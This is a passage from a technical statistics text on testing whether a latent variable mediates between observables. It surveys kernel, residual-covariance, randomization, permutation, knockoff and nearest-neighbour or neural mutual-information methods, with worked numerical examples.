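When the latent is continuous, most practical tests of mediation rely on regression. The analyst predicts each observable from the latent and checks whether the prediction errors, called residuals, are related. Suppose X1 and X2 are two of the 3072-number patches from the earlier bike example, taken from opposite ends of each photograph. The candidate latent Λ has five numbers: three for the colour of the paint, one for the strength of the light and one for its direction. If one patch tends to be redder than predicted from Λ in the same photographs where the other is, Λ does not account for all the dependence between them.

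*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* proves an exact version of this idea. X1 and X2 are independent given Λ if and only if

E[ w(Λ) × (f(X1) − E[f(X1)|Λ]) × (g(X2) − E[g(X2)|Λ]) ] = 0

for all functions f, g and w with finite mean square. Here f and g each pick out a feature of a patch, such as its average redness, and w gives some values of Λ more weight than others. No finite sample can check every function, so tests differ mainly in which functions they check.

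### Comparing similarities with a kernel

The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) covers a very large family of functions at once. Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, describe four steps, which look like this for n photographs:

1. Measure how similar each pair of photographs is, using the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)). It equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 when they are much further apart than the width σ. This gives three n × n matrices: K1 for the first patch together with Λ, K2 for the second patch, and KΛ for the latent alone. Centre each matrix so that its rows and columns average zero.
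2. Remove what Λ predicts. Kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth functions of Λ, leaves residuals given by the matrix R = ε(KΛ + εI)⁻¹, where a larger ε forces a smoother fit. The residual similarities are A = R K1 R and B = R K2 R.
3. Compute T = (1/n) Σ Aij Bij over all pairs of photographs. T is large if photographs whose first patches are more alike than Λ predicts also have second patches that are more alike than Λ predicts.
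4. Compare T with its distribution under mediation. For large n, this is approximately a weighted sum of independent squared standard normal variables, with weights calculated from A and B. The p-value is the proportion of simulated sums that exceed T.

K1 includes Λ as well as the first patch so that the test can detect dependence that changes with Λ. The weight w serves the same purpose in the formula above.

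In simulations with 200 and 400 rows and a latent of one to five dimensions, Zhang and colleagues found false positive rates close to the chosen levels of 1% and 5%. The test missed dependence more often as the latent gained dimensions, but far less often with 400 rows than with 200. The conditions were favourable because the observables were single numbers generated from fairly smooth functions of the latent.

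Zhang and colleagues' kernel widths would not suit the bike patches. They scaled each variable to a variance of 1 and used widths from 0.3 to 0.8. Two patches scaled this way are typically about 78 units apart, so every pair would have a similarity of almost exactly zero, making similar patches indistinguishable from different ones. For ordinary independence tests, they set the width to the median distance between rows, which would give a typical pair of patches a similarity of about 0.61.

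The theory behind the fourth step also has a weakness. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* notes that the original argument for the distribution of T works if the analyst knows the true regressions, but that it is unclear whether it works if the analyst estimates them by ridge regression. The original authors agreed that their proof has a gap.

### The generalised covariance measure

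The generalised covariance measure (GCM) of Shah and Peters is simpler, because it checks only one feature of each observable. Let x1 and x2 be the average redness of the two patches, and let f̂ and ĝ be any regressions that predict them from Λ. For each photograph, multiply the two residuals:

Ri = (x1,i − f̂(λi)) × (x2,i − ĝ(λi)).

The test statistic is

T = √n × (mean of the Ri) / (standard deviation of the Ri).

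If Λ mediates and the regressions are accurate enough, T is approximately standard normal. The test therefore rejects mediation at the 5% level when |T| exceeds 1.96.

To see what "accurate enough" means, let e1 and e2 be the residuals from the true regressions, and let Δ1 and Δ2 be the errors in the estimated regressions. Each product is then

(e1 + Δ1)(e2 + Δ2) = e1e2 + e1Δ2 + e2Δ1 + Δ1Δ2.

Under mediation, the first three terms average out to roughly zero. The last term does not if both regressions make similar mistakes, and T multiplies its average by √n. Shah and Peters therefore require the product of the two root-mean-square regression errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), as it does for many regression methods on smooth functions.

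For example, suppose each true residual has a standard deviation of 1, and both regressions miss the same small bump, each with a root-mean-square error of 0.1. With 10,000 rows, this shared error shifts T by about 1, and the test wrongly rejects mediation 17% of the time. With 100,000 rows and the same regression errors, it wrongly rejects 88% of the time. A larger sample helps only if the regression errors shrink fast enough as the sample grows.

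Dividing by the standard deviation of the products also matters, because it means the GCM does not have to assume that the variance of the residuals' product equals the product of their variances. Suppose X1 = ΛN1 and X2 = ΛN2, where Λ, N1 and N2 are independent standard normal variables. Λ mediates, and both regressions should predict zero. But both residuals tend to be large when Λ is far from zero, so a test of whether the residuals are fully independent will wrongly reject mediation. The usual test of partial correlation also fails here, with a false positive rate of about 26% at the 5% level, because it does assume that the variances multiply.

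For observables with many coordinates, Shah and Peters calculate T for every pair of coordinates and use the largest |T|. Two patches have about 9.4 million pairs but require only 6144 regressions. If all the pairs are independent, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 5.8. They prefer the largest value to a sum of squares because a sum would accumulate the regression bias from every pair.

### Dependence without residual covariance

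The GCM can detect dependence only if the residual covariance, averaged over Λ, is not zero. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* gives an example where Λ is standard normal and the residuals have correlation sin(βΛ). Positive and negative correlations cancel, so the average covariance is zero. If the residuals are jointly normal, the mediation error is about 0.8 bits for β = 1 and 1.0 bits for β = 3, but the GCM has no power at any sample size.

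A weighted version of the GCM can handle this case by reversing the sign of the product where the correlation is negative. But Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, point out that weights do not help if X2 = X1² + noise, where X1, Λ and the noise are independent standard normal variables. The covariance of X1 and X2 is then zero at every value of Λ, although X1 helps to predict X2.

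Their projected covariance measure (PCM) first learns which function of X1 to use. It takes X2 to be a single number:

1. On half the data, predict X2 from X1 and Λ together, then subtract the part of this prediction that Λ alone can supply. The result, f̂(X1, Λ), estimates what X1 adds. Dividing it by an estimate of the noise variance can increase power.
2. On the other half, regress both X2 and f̂(X1, Λ) on Λ.
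3. Calculate the GCM statistic from these residuals, and reject mediation at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645.

The test is one-sided because f̂ should have a positive covariance with X2. In the squared example, f̂ is close to X1² − 1, whose covariance with X2 is 2. Different random splits can give different results, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging the statistic over several splits. They used six in their simulations.

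The PCM still doesn't test mediation in full. It tests whether X1 improves the prediction of the mean of X2, so it misses cases where X1 affects only the spread. In one of the paper's simulations, the noise in X2 has a standard deviation of 1.5 when X1 is positive and 0.5 otherwise. This satisfies the PCM's null hypothesis, although X1 carries information about X2. If X2 has only two values, its mean determines its whole distribution, so this problem doesn't arise. For a patch of pixels, the analyst has to choose one or more numerical features to predict, and a failure to reject applies only to those features.

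### False rejections from imperfect regression

Shah and Peters showed that regression errors can easily cause false rejections. They generated two observables by adding independent noise to the same function of Λ, exp(−Λ²/2) sin(aΛ), so Λ mediates perfectly. A larger a makes the function oscillate faster, which makes it harder to learn. When they used boosted regression trees, the GCM's false positive rate exceeded 5% at 100, 1000 and 10,000 rows once a was large enough.

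Lundborg and colleagues compared several tests on a similar problem. Their latent had seven dimensions, but both observables depended on it only through the same sine wave in the first dimension. They generated 2500 datasets at each of three sample sizes from 250 to 1000 rows. KCI rejected true mediation so often that they left it out of their power comparisons. The PCM with a single split had a false positive rate close to 5% in the larger samples, and averaging over splits lowered the rate further.

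*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* isolates the effect of errors shared between regressions. Its experiment uses a three-dimensional latent, with 200 rows to fit the regressions and another 200 for the test. At the 5% level, KCI wrongly rejects mediation in 21% of runs when both observables depend on the same coordinate of the latent, and in 10% when they depend on different coordinates. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the second is uncertain by several percentage points, but the difference fits the theory. Regressions on the same coordinate are more likely to have errors in the same places, and the test treats these shared errors as dependence.

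The experiment closest to the bike example uses photographs of faces. An earlier study tested whether a person's age depends on the full image, given the same image with one region masked. Its p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the masked region was not important for judging age. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* repeated the test with the same neural network, but trained it from scratch instead of pretraining it on other images. The age predictions became less accurate, and the p-values fell for every region. Because the faces were the same in both cases, the drop in p-values came entirely from the poorer regression.

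Two recent benchmarks, *GFCM* (2026) and *MixCIT* (2026), each compare a new test with established ones and report similar problems. In *MixCIT*, KCI detected dependence reliably in samples of 1000 to 5000 rows, but its false positive rate reached 15% at 5000 rows in a nonlinear case with both discrete and continuous variables. The false positive rate of Fisher's z-test, which assumes linear relationships, reached 55% in a nonlinear case with only continuous variables. *MixCIT* suggests that KCI's kernel settings may be unstable. Regression errors that shrink too slowly would also explain why the problem appeared as the sample grew.

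*GFCM* measures power after adjusting each test's threshold to give exactly 5% false positives on matched data where conditional independence holds. It uses 500 repetitions at both 2000 and 100,000 rows. The adjustment prevents a test from appearing powerful simply by rejecting too often. But an analyst with real photographs has no matched dataset in which mediation is known to hold, and so may not achieve the adjusted power.

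### Kernel choice and sample splitting

KCI's power depends heavily on the width of the kernel for Λ. In the example with residual correlation sin(βΛ), a kernel that is too wide averages positive and negative correlations together, while one that is too narrow compares too few rows. For β = 3, increasing the width from 0.3 to 2 reduces the true value of the statistic by a factor of about 73. Software often reuses a kernel that works well for the regressions, but this can be a poor choice because the observables may vary slowly with Λ while the dependence between them varies quickly.

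*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* instead chooses the width that maximizes the estimated signal-to-noise ratio on the training rows. With β = 3 and 200 test rows, this detected dependence that KCI with its usual kernel mostly missed. But it can increase false positives. When the regressions had only 200 training rows, some widths gave far too many false positives, and maximizing the ratio tends to select those widths because regression errors look like a strong signal there. With 1000 training rows, the false positive rate stayed under control at every width tested.

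Choosing the kernel on one part of the data and testing on another does not solve this problem. Suppose the regressions are fixed and slightly wrong. As the number of test rows n grows, the KCI average settles at a small positive value, but the rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the test eventually rejects every time, even if the training and test rows are independent.

Splitting the data can also make the regressions worse. Shah and Peters usually recommend fitting the GCM's regressions on the same rows used for the test, because prediction errors tend to be larger on new rows. Lundborg and colleagues do this for the final regressions in the PCM and split the data only to learn f̂ separately. SplitKCI, a test from *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024), splits the data differently. It fits two regressions for the same observable on separate training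 rows, so that they share fewer accidental errors. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* reports that this method reduces false rejections but describes it as far from a full solution.

### A p-value is not an error in bits

Even when a test works as intended, its p-value does not measure the mediation error. If the residuals are jointly normal with correlation r, the mediation error is −½ log(1 − r²) and the GCM statistic is centred near r√n. The test rejects about half the time when the mediation error is about 2.8/n bits, which is 0.014 bits for 200 rows, 0.00028 bits for 10,000 and 0.0000028 bits for a million. An error of a few millionths of a bit makes no practical difference to the bound on H(Λ′|Λ), so a rejection from a million rows may be correct and still give no reason to discard the latent.

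A large error can also escape detection. Suppose each of the 3072 numbers in the first patch has a residual correlation of 0.02 with the matching number in the second, and the residuals are otherwise independent. The mediation errors then add up to 0.89 bits. With 10,000 photographs, the GCM statistic for each matching pair averages about 2, well below the threshold of 5.8. The test based on the largest value rejects mediation only about one time in five.

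Adding dimensions to the latent can make a failure to reject even less informative. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that most tests lose power sharply as the number of conditioning variables grows, even when the dependence stays the same. For partial correlation, it attributes this to losing one degree of freedom per variable, but that loss is negligible with five variables and 10,000 rows. For flexible tests, the greater problem is that the data become sparse in five dimensions, so the analyst has fewer rows with similar values of Λ to compare.

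The average residual covariance is more useful than its p-value because it gives a lower bound on the mediation error. If both features are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and their average residual covariance is c, the mediation error is at least 8c² nats, by the relation between total variation distance and KL divergence used earlier. With sufficiently accurate regressions, the analyst can calculate a confidence interval for c. If the whole interval lies above 0.05, for example, the mediation error is at least 0.02 nats, or 0.029 bits.

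A similar bound applies to τ, the effect that the PCM is designed to detect. Lundborg and colleagues define τ as the mean squared change in the prediction of X2 when X1 is added to Λ. If X2 lies between 0 and 1, the mediation error is at least 2τ nats. But existing methods for estimating τ become unreliable when it is near zero, and Lundborg and colleagues leave confidence intervals that work for every value of τ as an open problem.

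Neither lower bound can exceed 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), because c and τ are at most 0.25. Neither c nor τ gives an upper bound, since both can be zero when X1 and X2 share a lot of information. An analyst can therefore use these tests to reject a poor mediator if the regressions are good, but cannot use a high p-value as the mediation error in a bound on H(Λ′|Λ).

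## Randomization, permutation and knockoff tests of mediation

Kernel and residual tests can reject true mediation when their regressions are inaccurate. An analyst who can generate new values of X1 for any given Λ doesn't need those regressions and can keep the false positive rate at or below 5% at every sample size. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, proposed such a test, the conditional randomization test (CRT):

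1. Choose a statistic T that measures the association between X1 and X2, such as their correlation.
2. In every row, keep Λ and X2 but replace X1 with a fresh draw from P(X1|Λ). Do this M times to get M copies of the dataset.
3. Compute T for the real data and for each copy.
4. Count the copies whose T is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by M + 1.

This p-value is valid for any fixed values of Λ and X2. If Λ mediates, X2 provides no further information about X1, so the real X1 column is a draw from P(X1|Λ), just as the M copies are. These M + 1 draws are independent, so the real T is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 values of T. With 999 copies, the p-value is 0.05 or less only if the real T is among the 50 largest of 1000, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only raise the p-value.

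This argument holds for any number of rows or dimensions and any T chosen without looking at the real X1. For example, T could be the accuracy of a neural network that predicts X2 from X1 and Λ, if the analyst trains a new network in the same way on each copy. A poor choice of T reduces power but cannot cause extra false positives.

In the example of Carol's coin, suppose the candidate latent is the median of the first batch. A fresh head count for that batch is then equally likely to be any number from 500 to 1000 if the median is 1, or any number from 0 to 499 if it is 0. The real head counts of the two batches have a correlation of about 0.998, but the fresh counts have a correlation of only about 0.75 with the second batch. Twenty rows are enough to reject the median as a mediator with the smallest possible p-value.

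The theorem of Shah and Peters does not rule out this test, because it applies when the analyst knows nothing about P(X1|Λ). If Λ encodes X1 in its later digits, every fresh draw of X1 is almost identical to the real value, so T barely changes and the test has almost no power.

### Drawing X1 from a simulation

A generative model that takes Λ as an input can supply the fresh draws of X1 even if nobody can write down P(X1|Λ). Suppose a gas simulation lets molecules drift between two chunks. To get a fresh draw of the first chunk, the analyst reruns the whole simulation at the same temperature with new random numbers and keeps only that chunk. No test is needed if the model generates the two chunks independently given the temperature.

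When the model computes Λ from the observables, the analyst has to rerun it until Λ takes the required value. This takes about two attempts for Carol's median but is impractical for a latent with billions of equally likely values.

With real data, a rejection may mean either that Λ does not mediate or that the model's P(X1|Λ) is wrong. This ambiguity matters most when the analyst has no measurements of Λ and fills in the Λ column from the model's P(Λ|X), because errors in the model then affect both Λ and the fresh draws of X1.

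If the analyst has a formula for P(X1|Λ), they can also get a lower bound on the mediation error in bits. For any predictor q of X1,

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≥ E log [ q(X1|Λ,X2) / P(X1|Λ) ],

because the difference between the two sides is a KL divergence. The analyst can estimate the right side on held-out rows, with a margin like the one for log loss. Unlike the bounds from residual covariance, this one is not limited to 0.72 bits. For Carol's median, a predictor based on the coin formula would recover the full 2.9 bits.

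### The price of an estimated distribution

Analysts often have to estimate P(X1|Λ). Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, proved that the false positive rate is then at most

α + E[ total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the whole X1 column ].

The distance covers all n rows together, so small errors add up. Suppose X1 is a thermometer reading with a normally distributed error, and the estimated mean is wrong by δ standard deviations in every row. The distance is then at most δ√n/2. With 10,000 rows, this bound keeps the excess within five percentage points only if δ is at most 0.001.

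Berrett and colleagues also showed that the bound is tight for the CRT. With many copies, some choice of T and α produces an excess almost equal to this distance. But simple statistics are usually less sensitive. Their simulations used 50 test rows, a 20-dimensional latent and correlation as the statistic, with P(X1|Λ) estimated from separate rows. The false positive rate was already very close to 5% once there were more than 50 separate rows, although the bound guarantees nothing with so few rows.

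The separate rows need only X1 and Λ, which helps when X2 is expensive to measure. With n test rows and a typical k-parameter model fitted to N separate rows, the bound on the excess is about ½√(nk/N). For n = 1000 and k = 10, reducing the bound to five percentage points takes about a million separate rows.

### Permuting the observed values

Berrett and colleagues proposed the conditional permutation test to reduce the effect of these errors. The test reassigns the observed values of X1 to different rows instead of drawing new values. It samples each arrangement with probability proportional to the product of q(x1|λ) over the rows, where q is the estimated density.

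Their sampler splits the rows into random pairs and decides whether to swap the X1 values in each pair. For rows i and j, the odds of a swap are

[ q(xj|λi) q(xi|λj) ] / [ q(xi|λi) q(xj|λj) ].

Suppose the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.01°C. If two rows have true temperatures of 20.00°C and 20.01°C and the readings are exactly right, the odds of a swap are 0.37, so the sampler swaps them 27% of the time. If the temperatures are 20°C and 21°C, it essentially never swaps them.

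The sampler repeats this with new pairs, 50 times in the experiments. To keep the copies exchangeable with the real data, it first runs from the real arrangement to an intermediate one, then starts a separate run from there for each copy.

This test is valid even if q is wrong by a factor that depends only on x1 times a factor that depends only on λ. For example, suppose the thermometer is accurate but the analyst's model assumes it reads 0.05°C too high. The swap odds are the same as before, so the permutation test is still exact. But if T measures how close X1 is to a second thermometer's reading, the CRT will reject almost every time, because the fresh readings are all 0.05°C too high. In simulations with the wrong formula for the mean of X1, the permutation test often had far fewer false positives than the CRT. In separate simulations with the correct distribution, the permutation test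 was only slightly less powerful.

Berrett and colleagues applied both tests to data from a bike-sharing system in Washington, D.C., to check whether the duration of a ride depends on other variables once the route and time of day are known. They estimated the distribution of durations from 149,912 rides in September and November 2011, and tested 7346 rides from October. For rider type (member or casual user), both tests gave a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible with 1000 copies. If the estimated distribution is accurate enough, route and time of day therefore do not fully mediate between duration and rider type. The p-values were 0.11 and 0.13 for the date, and 0.20 and 0.21 for the day of the week, so the tests did not detect remaining dependence on either variable.

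### Learned samplers

When X1 is a patch of pixels, a normal distribution is a poor model, so the analyst needs a more flexible sampler. *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (2026) describes a shift from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, to diffusion and flow models, which learn to turn random noise into samples step by step.

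Error still accumulates with better samplers. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers training the sampler on n rows and testing on another n. For the existing bound to guarantee that the excess false positives vanish, the sampler's error per row must shrink faster than 1/n. Even simple parametric models typically achieve only 1/√n, and flexible ones are usually slower. The bound's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learned sampler may do better in practice.

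Yang and colleagues address this by also training the diffusion model on related datasets, with weights that balance the benefit of more data against differences between the datasets. They prove that the false positive rate approaches the chosen level if the conditional distributions in the related datasets are close enough to the target. For a natural latent, simulated data could serve as a related dataset, but the analyst would have to justify assuming that its conditional distributions are close enough.

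*Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) adds a check of whether the sampler fits the data. The check can catch a bad sampler, but passing it does not prove that the sampler is good. If the sampler's mean is wrong by 0.01 standard deviations, a standard check on 10,000 rows detects the error only 17% of the time. The same error can raise the CRT's false positive rate from 5% to 26% if T is sensitive to it.

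Training a sampler for every test is also slow. *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) reuses one flow model across many tests, which could help an analyst check many pairs of observables.

### Shuffling within bins of the latent

Local permutation avoids estimating P(X1|Λ). The analyst divides the rows into bins with similar values of Λ, shuffles X2 within each bin, and compares T for the real and shuffled data. If Λ is discrete and each bin contains a single value of Λ, the test is exact for any T.

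With a continuous latent, the test is only approximate, because Λ still varies within each bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* proves that, if the distribution of each observable changes smoothly with Λ, the false positive rate is at most

α + C √n L² h²,

where h is the width of the widest bin, L limits how fast the distributions change, and C is a constant. This requires smoothness in Hellinger distance, a relative of total variation distance. If the distributions are smooth only in total variation distance, the excess is proportional to √n L h.

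More data can therefore make false positives more common unless the bins become narrower. Suppose two thermometers each have an error of 0.01°C, the true temperature varies over 1°C, and the bins are 0.01°C wide. The temperature mediates perfectly, but because it varies within each bin, the readings in a bin still have a correlation of about 0.08. With about 750 rows, a local permutation test based on correlation will wrongly reject mediation half the time. If the bins are half as wide, the test reaches that false rejection rate at about 9400 rows.

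Narrow bins reduce power because fewer rows share a bin. More generally, the paper proves that a test valid for every discrete latent has almost no power if values of Λ rarely repeat. With 1000 rows and a latent distributed uniformly over 2^64 values, such a test at the 5% level has less than 6% power against any alternative. The paper's double-binning method reduces the conflict between validity and power by shuffling within narrow bins but computing T over wider ones.

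*Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) shuffles one observable across all the rows and refits the regressions of the generalised or projected covariance measure after each shuffle. The test has an exact guarantee when the shuffled observable is independent of the other observable and Λ together. A useful natural latent cannot meet this condition, because each observable must nearly determine Λ.

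### Finding the dependent observables with knockoffs

An analyst with many observables may want to know which of them still carry information about X1 once Λ is known. If Λ mediated perfectly, testing 1000 observables separately at the 5% level would give about 50 false positives. Analysts often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected proportion of false positives among the observables selected.

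The analyst could compute a CRT p-value for each observable and apply a standard correction, but this requires a huge number of copies. In a simulation by Candès and colleagues with 600 variables, the CRT was somewhat more powerful than their knockoff method but took about three years of serial computing time, compared with about six hours for knockoffs.

A knockoff is an artificial version of an observable that serves as its control. Candès and colleagues require that swapping any set of observables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged. For a test of mediation, this must hold given Λ. The analyst must also create the knockoffs without looking at X1. If the other observables are independent of one another given Λ, a fresh draw from P(Xj|Λ) is a valid knockoff for Xj.

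For example, suppose 51 thermometers measure the temperature of a water bath, and each has an independent error. The first thermometer also picks up half the error of each of eight others through faulty wiring. Given the temperature, the other 50 readings are independent, but the first is not independent of the eight, and the mediation error is 0.79 bits. For each of the 50, the analyst makes a knockoff by adding a fresh random error to the true temperature. They then compute

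Wj = |correlation of thermometer 1's error with thermometer j's error| − |the same correlation with the knockoff's error|.

A large positive Wj suggests that thermometer j carries extra information about the first reading. If it carries none, swapping it with its knockoff leaves the distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of Wj, so Wj is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of values below −t therefore estimates the number of false positives above t. To keep the false discovery rate at or below q, the method chooses the smallest t for which

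(1 + number of Wj ≤ −t) / (number of Wj ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects every observable with Wj ≥ t. With 400 rows, a typical result might be:

| Threshold t | Wj ≥ t | Wj ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 5 | 0.46 |

For q = 0.2, the threshold is 0.08 and the method selects ten thermometers: the eight with faulty wiring and two false positives.

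The method selects either nothing or at least 1/q observables, which is five here. If only three thermometers had faulty wiring, it would select nothing about three-quarters of the time, however large their W values. An empty selection is therefore weak evidence of mediation. But if Λ does mediate, every observable the method selects is a false discovery, so the chance that it selects any is at most q.

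Knockoffs also test each observable given Λ and all the other observables. If two thermometers always gave identical readings, neither would add information to the other, and the method would treat both as uninformative even if both depended on X1. Near-duplicates also reduce power. If two observables have a correlation of 0.95 given Λ and are otherwise alike, each must have a correlation of at least 0.9 with its own knockoff, which makes it hard to distinguish from that knockoff.

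Candès and colleagues faced this problem when they applied knockoffs to Crohn's disease, with disease status as X1 and no latent. They had data on 377,749 genetic variants in 4913 people. Because nearby variants are often highly correlated, they grouped the variants into 71,145 clusters and tested one representative of each. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, they selected 18 clusters on average, compared with 9 in the original analysis of the same data. A later study with about ten times as many people confirmed seven of the eight clusters they selected most often.

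They had to estimate the joint distribution of the variants, so the guarantee on the false discovery rate was not exact. But when they simulated disease outcomes using the real genetic data, the rate stayed close to or below the target, even when they deliberately distorted the estimate.

The selections also depended on the random knockoffs. Over ten runs, Candès and colleagues selected 38 different clusters at least once but only five every time. *SelectPFN* (2026) cites a later method that reduces this variation. It also notes that the power of knockoffs, unlike their validity, depends entirely on the statistic.

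## Images and protein embeddings: estimating mutual information in high dimensions

Randomization and regression tests can reject a poor mediator, but the bound on H(Λ′|Λ) needs the size of the mediation error. For patches of pixels, an analyst cannot get this by counting repeated values, because there are none. The alternatives use distances between rows or trained neural networks, and most of them estimate the ordinary mutual information I(X1;X2). This still helps if Λ has finitely many values, because

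I(X1;X2) − H(Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2) − H(Λ) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2).

The left side holds because Λ can account for at most H(Λ) of what the observables share. Suppose Λ is the colour of a bike's paint, with ten equally common colours, so H(Λ) is 3.32 bits. If two patches share 5 bits and each redundancy error is 0.1 bits, the mediation error is between 1.68 and 1.88 bits. The patches must share something besides the colour, such as the lighting.

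### Counting nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004) introduced the standard estimator for continuous variables, usually called KSG. It takes three steps for each of the N rows:

1. Measure the distance to every other row as the larger of the distance in X1 and the distance in X2. Let ε be the distance to the kth nearest row.
2. Count the rows closer than ε in X1 alone (n1) and in X2 alone (n2).
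3. Compute ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n1 + 1) − ψ(n2 + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The average over all rows is the estimate in nats. If X1 and X2 are independent, about n1n2/N rows should be close in both, so k is near that number and the terms roughly cancel. With 10,000 rows and 100 neighbours in each observable, we would expect one row to be close in both under independence. If three rows are close in both, the row contributes 0.91 nats.

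KSG assumes that the density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. When X1 nearly determines X2, the rows lie along a thin strip, and a square around any of them is mostly empty. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015) proved that the number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the true mutual information. The formula shows why so many are needed. At least k − 1 rows are closer than ε in one observable and at least k in the other, so the estimate never exceeds ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1).

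If two thermometers with independent errors of 0.01°C measure the same temperatures, spread evenly over a 100°C range, their readings share 7.4 nats (10.7 bits) of mutual information. With k = 3 and 1000 rows, KSG cannot return more than 5.7 nats. It needs at least 6000 rows to be able to return the true value.

A conditional version of KSG measures ε in X1, X2 and Λ together and averages

ψ(k) + ψ(nΛ + 1) − ψ(n1Λ + 1) − ψ(n2Λ + 1),

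where n1Λ counts the rows closer than ε in both X1 and Λ, and the other counts are similar. Its typical mistake is to make a latent look like a better mediator than it is. In the thermometer example with 1000 rows, the third nearest row is about 0.15°C away, which is 15 times the error of a reading. At that distance, rows that are close in temperature are close in everything, so all the counts are nearly equal and the estimate is close to zero. It would be just as close to zero if the two errors had a correlation of 0.9, which makes the true mediation error 1.2 bits. Shrinking the neighbourhoods to the size of the errors takes more than 15,000 rows, and that is with only three dimensions.

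### Recognizing real pairs

Neural estimators train a network to distinguish real pairs of observables from shuffled ones. They rely on a lower bound on KL divergence due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any bounded function T,

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T].

The proof uses the distribution G obtained by multiplying Q by e^T and dividing by E_Q[e^T] so that the probabilities sum to one. The right side is the expectation of ln(G/Q) under P, which equals D(P‖Q) − D(P‖G). Since D(P‖G) is never negative, the right side is at most D(P‖Q). The two sides are equal when T is ln(P/Q) plus any constant.

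If P is the joint distribution of the observables and Q is the product of their marginals, D(P‖Q) is the mutual information. Shuffling one column gives samples from Q. The MINE estimator trains a network T, called the critic, to maximize the right side.

The difficulty is the second term. The average of an exponential can depend almost entirely on a few rare pairs that the sample doesn't contain. Song and Ermon (2019) showed that a perfect critic has this problem too. With the best T, e^T averages 1 over shuffled pairs, but its variance is at least e^I − 1, where I is the true mutual information in nats. For n shuffled pairs, the variance of the estimate is therefore at least about (e^I − 1)/n. This gives a minimum number of pairs for a standard deviation of 0.1 nats:

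| True mutual information (nats) | Shuffled pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 170 |
| 3 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 2.2 million |

Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits the critic to a range from −τ to τ in the second term. This reduces the variance, but the estimate is no longer a lower bound, because limiting the critic can make the subtracted term too small.

InfoNCE avoids the unstable average by turning the problem into a multiple-choice test. From a batch of K photographs, take one first patch and all K second patches, and let the critic assign each second patch a probability of being the match, in proportion to e^T. The estimate is

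ln K − (average log loss of these probabilities).

Log loss is never negative, so the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed ln K nats, even if the patches share hundreds of bits. For a batch of 128, the limit is 7 bits.

InfoNCE is a lower bound on I(X1;X2) for the same reason that log loss bounds redundancy error. Let J be the position of the matching patch, so that J has entropy ln K. The expected loss is at least the uncertainty about J that remains once all the patches are known, so the expected value of InfoNCE is at most the information that the patches provide about J. This information is at most I(X1;X2), because the first patch depends on J and the second patches only through its own match. The argument requires a critic that was not fitted to the batch it is scored on.

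### The ln N ceiling

The limits on KSG and InfoNCE are examples of a general one. McAllester and Stratos considered any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information, with the requirement that the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution. They proved that for N of at least 50, and whatever distribution the data come from, such a method returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. This is 23 nats (34 bits) for 10,000 samples and 33 nats (47 bits) for a million. (The simpler limit of ln N applies to KL divergence when the analyst knows P exactly and has samples only from Q.)

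The proof uses the fact that mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. It takes a variable with enormous entropy and constructs a replacement distribution that keeps the 34N² most common values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another 34N² values. The replacement's entropy is at most ln(68N²), or about 2 ln N + 4.2 nats. A sample can distinguish the two distributions only if one of the rare values appears twice, which happens less than 2% of the time under either. A method that is valid for the replacement must return a value below the replacement's entropy, so it will usually do the same for the original. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof of an earlier claim that MINE needs only a polynomial number of samples.

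The ceiling is often harmless for mediation error, because an analyst who wants to reject a latent needs to show an error of perhaps half a bit, far below 34 bits. It matters, however, when the analyst compares I(X1;X2) with H(Λ). If Λ has 10 bits of entropy, an InfoNCE estimate limited to 7 bits can't show any mediation error. For a continuous Λ, the ceiling is irrelevant, because the Shah–Peters theorem already rules out any positive lower bound that holds for every distribution.

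### Tests with known answers

To check an estimator, researchers need realistic data whose mutual information they know. The largest standard collection, by Czyż and colleagues (2023), has 40 tasks with up to 50 dimensions per variable. They started from distributions with a known formula, such as the multivariate normal, and applied transformations that preserve mutual information, such as winding the data into a spiral.

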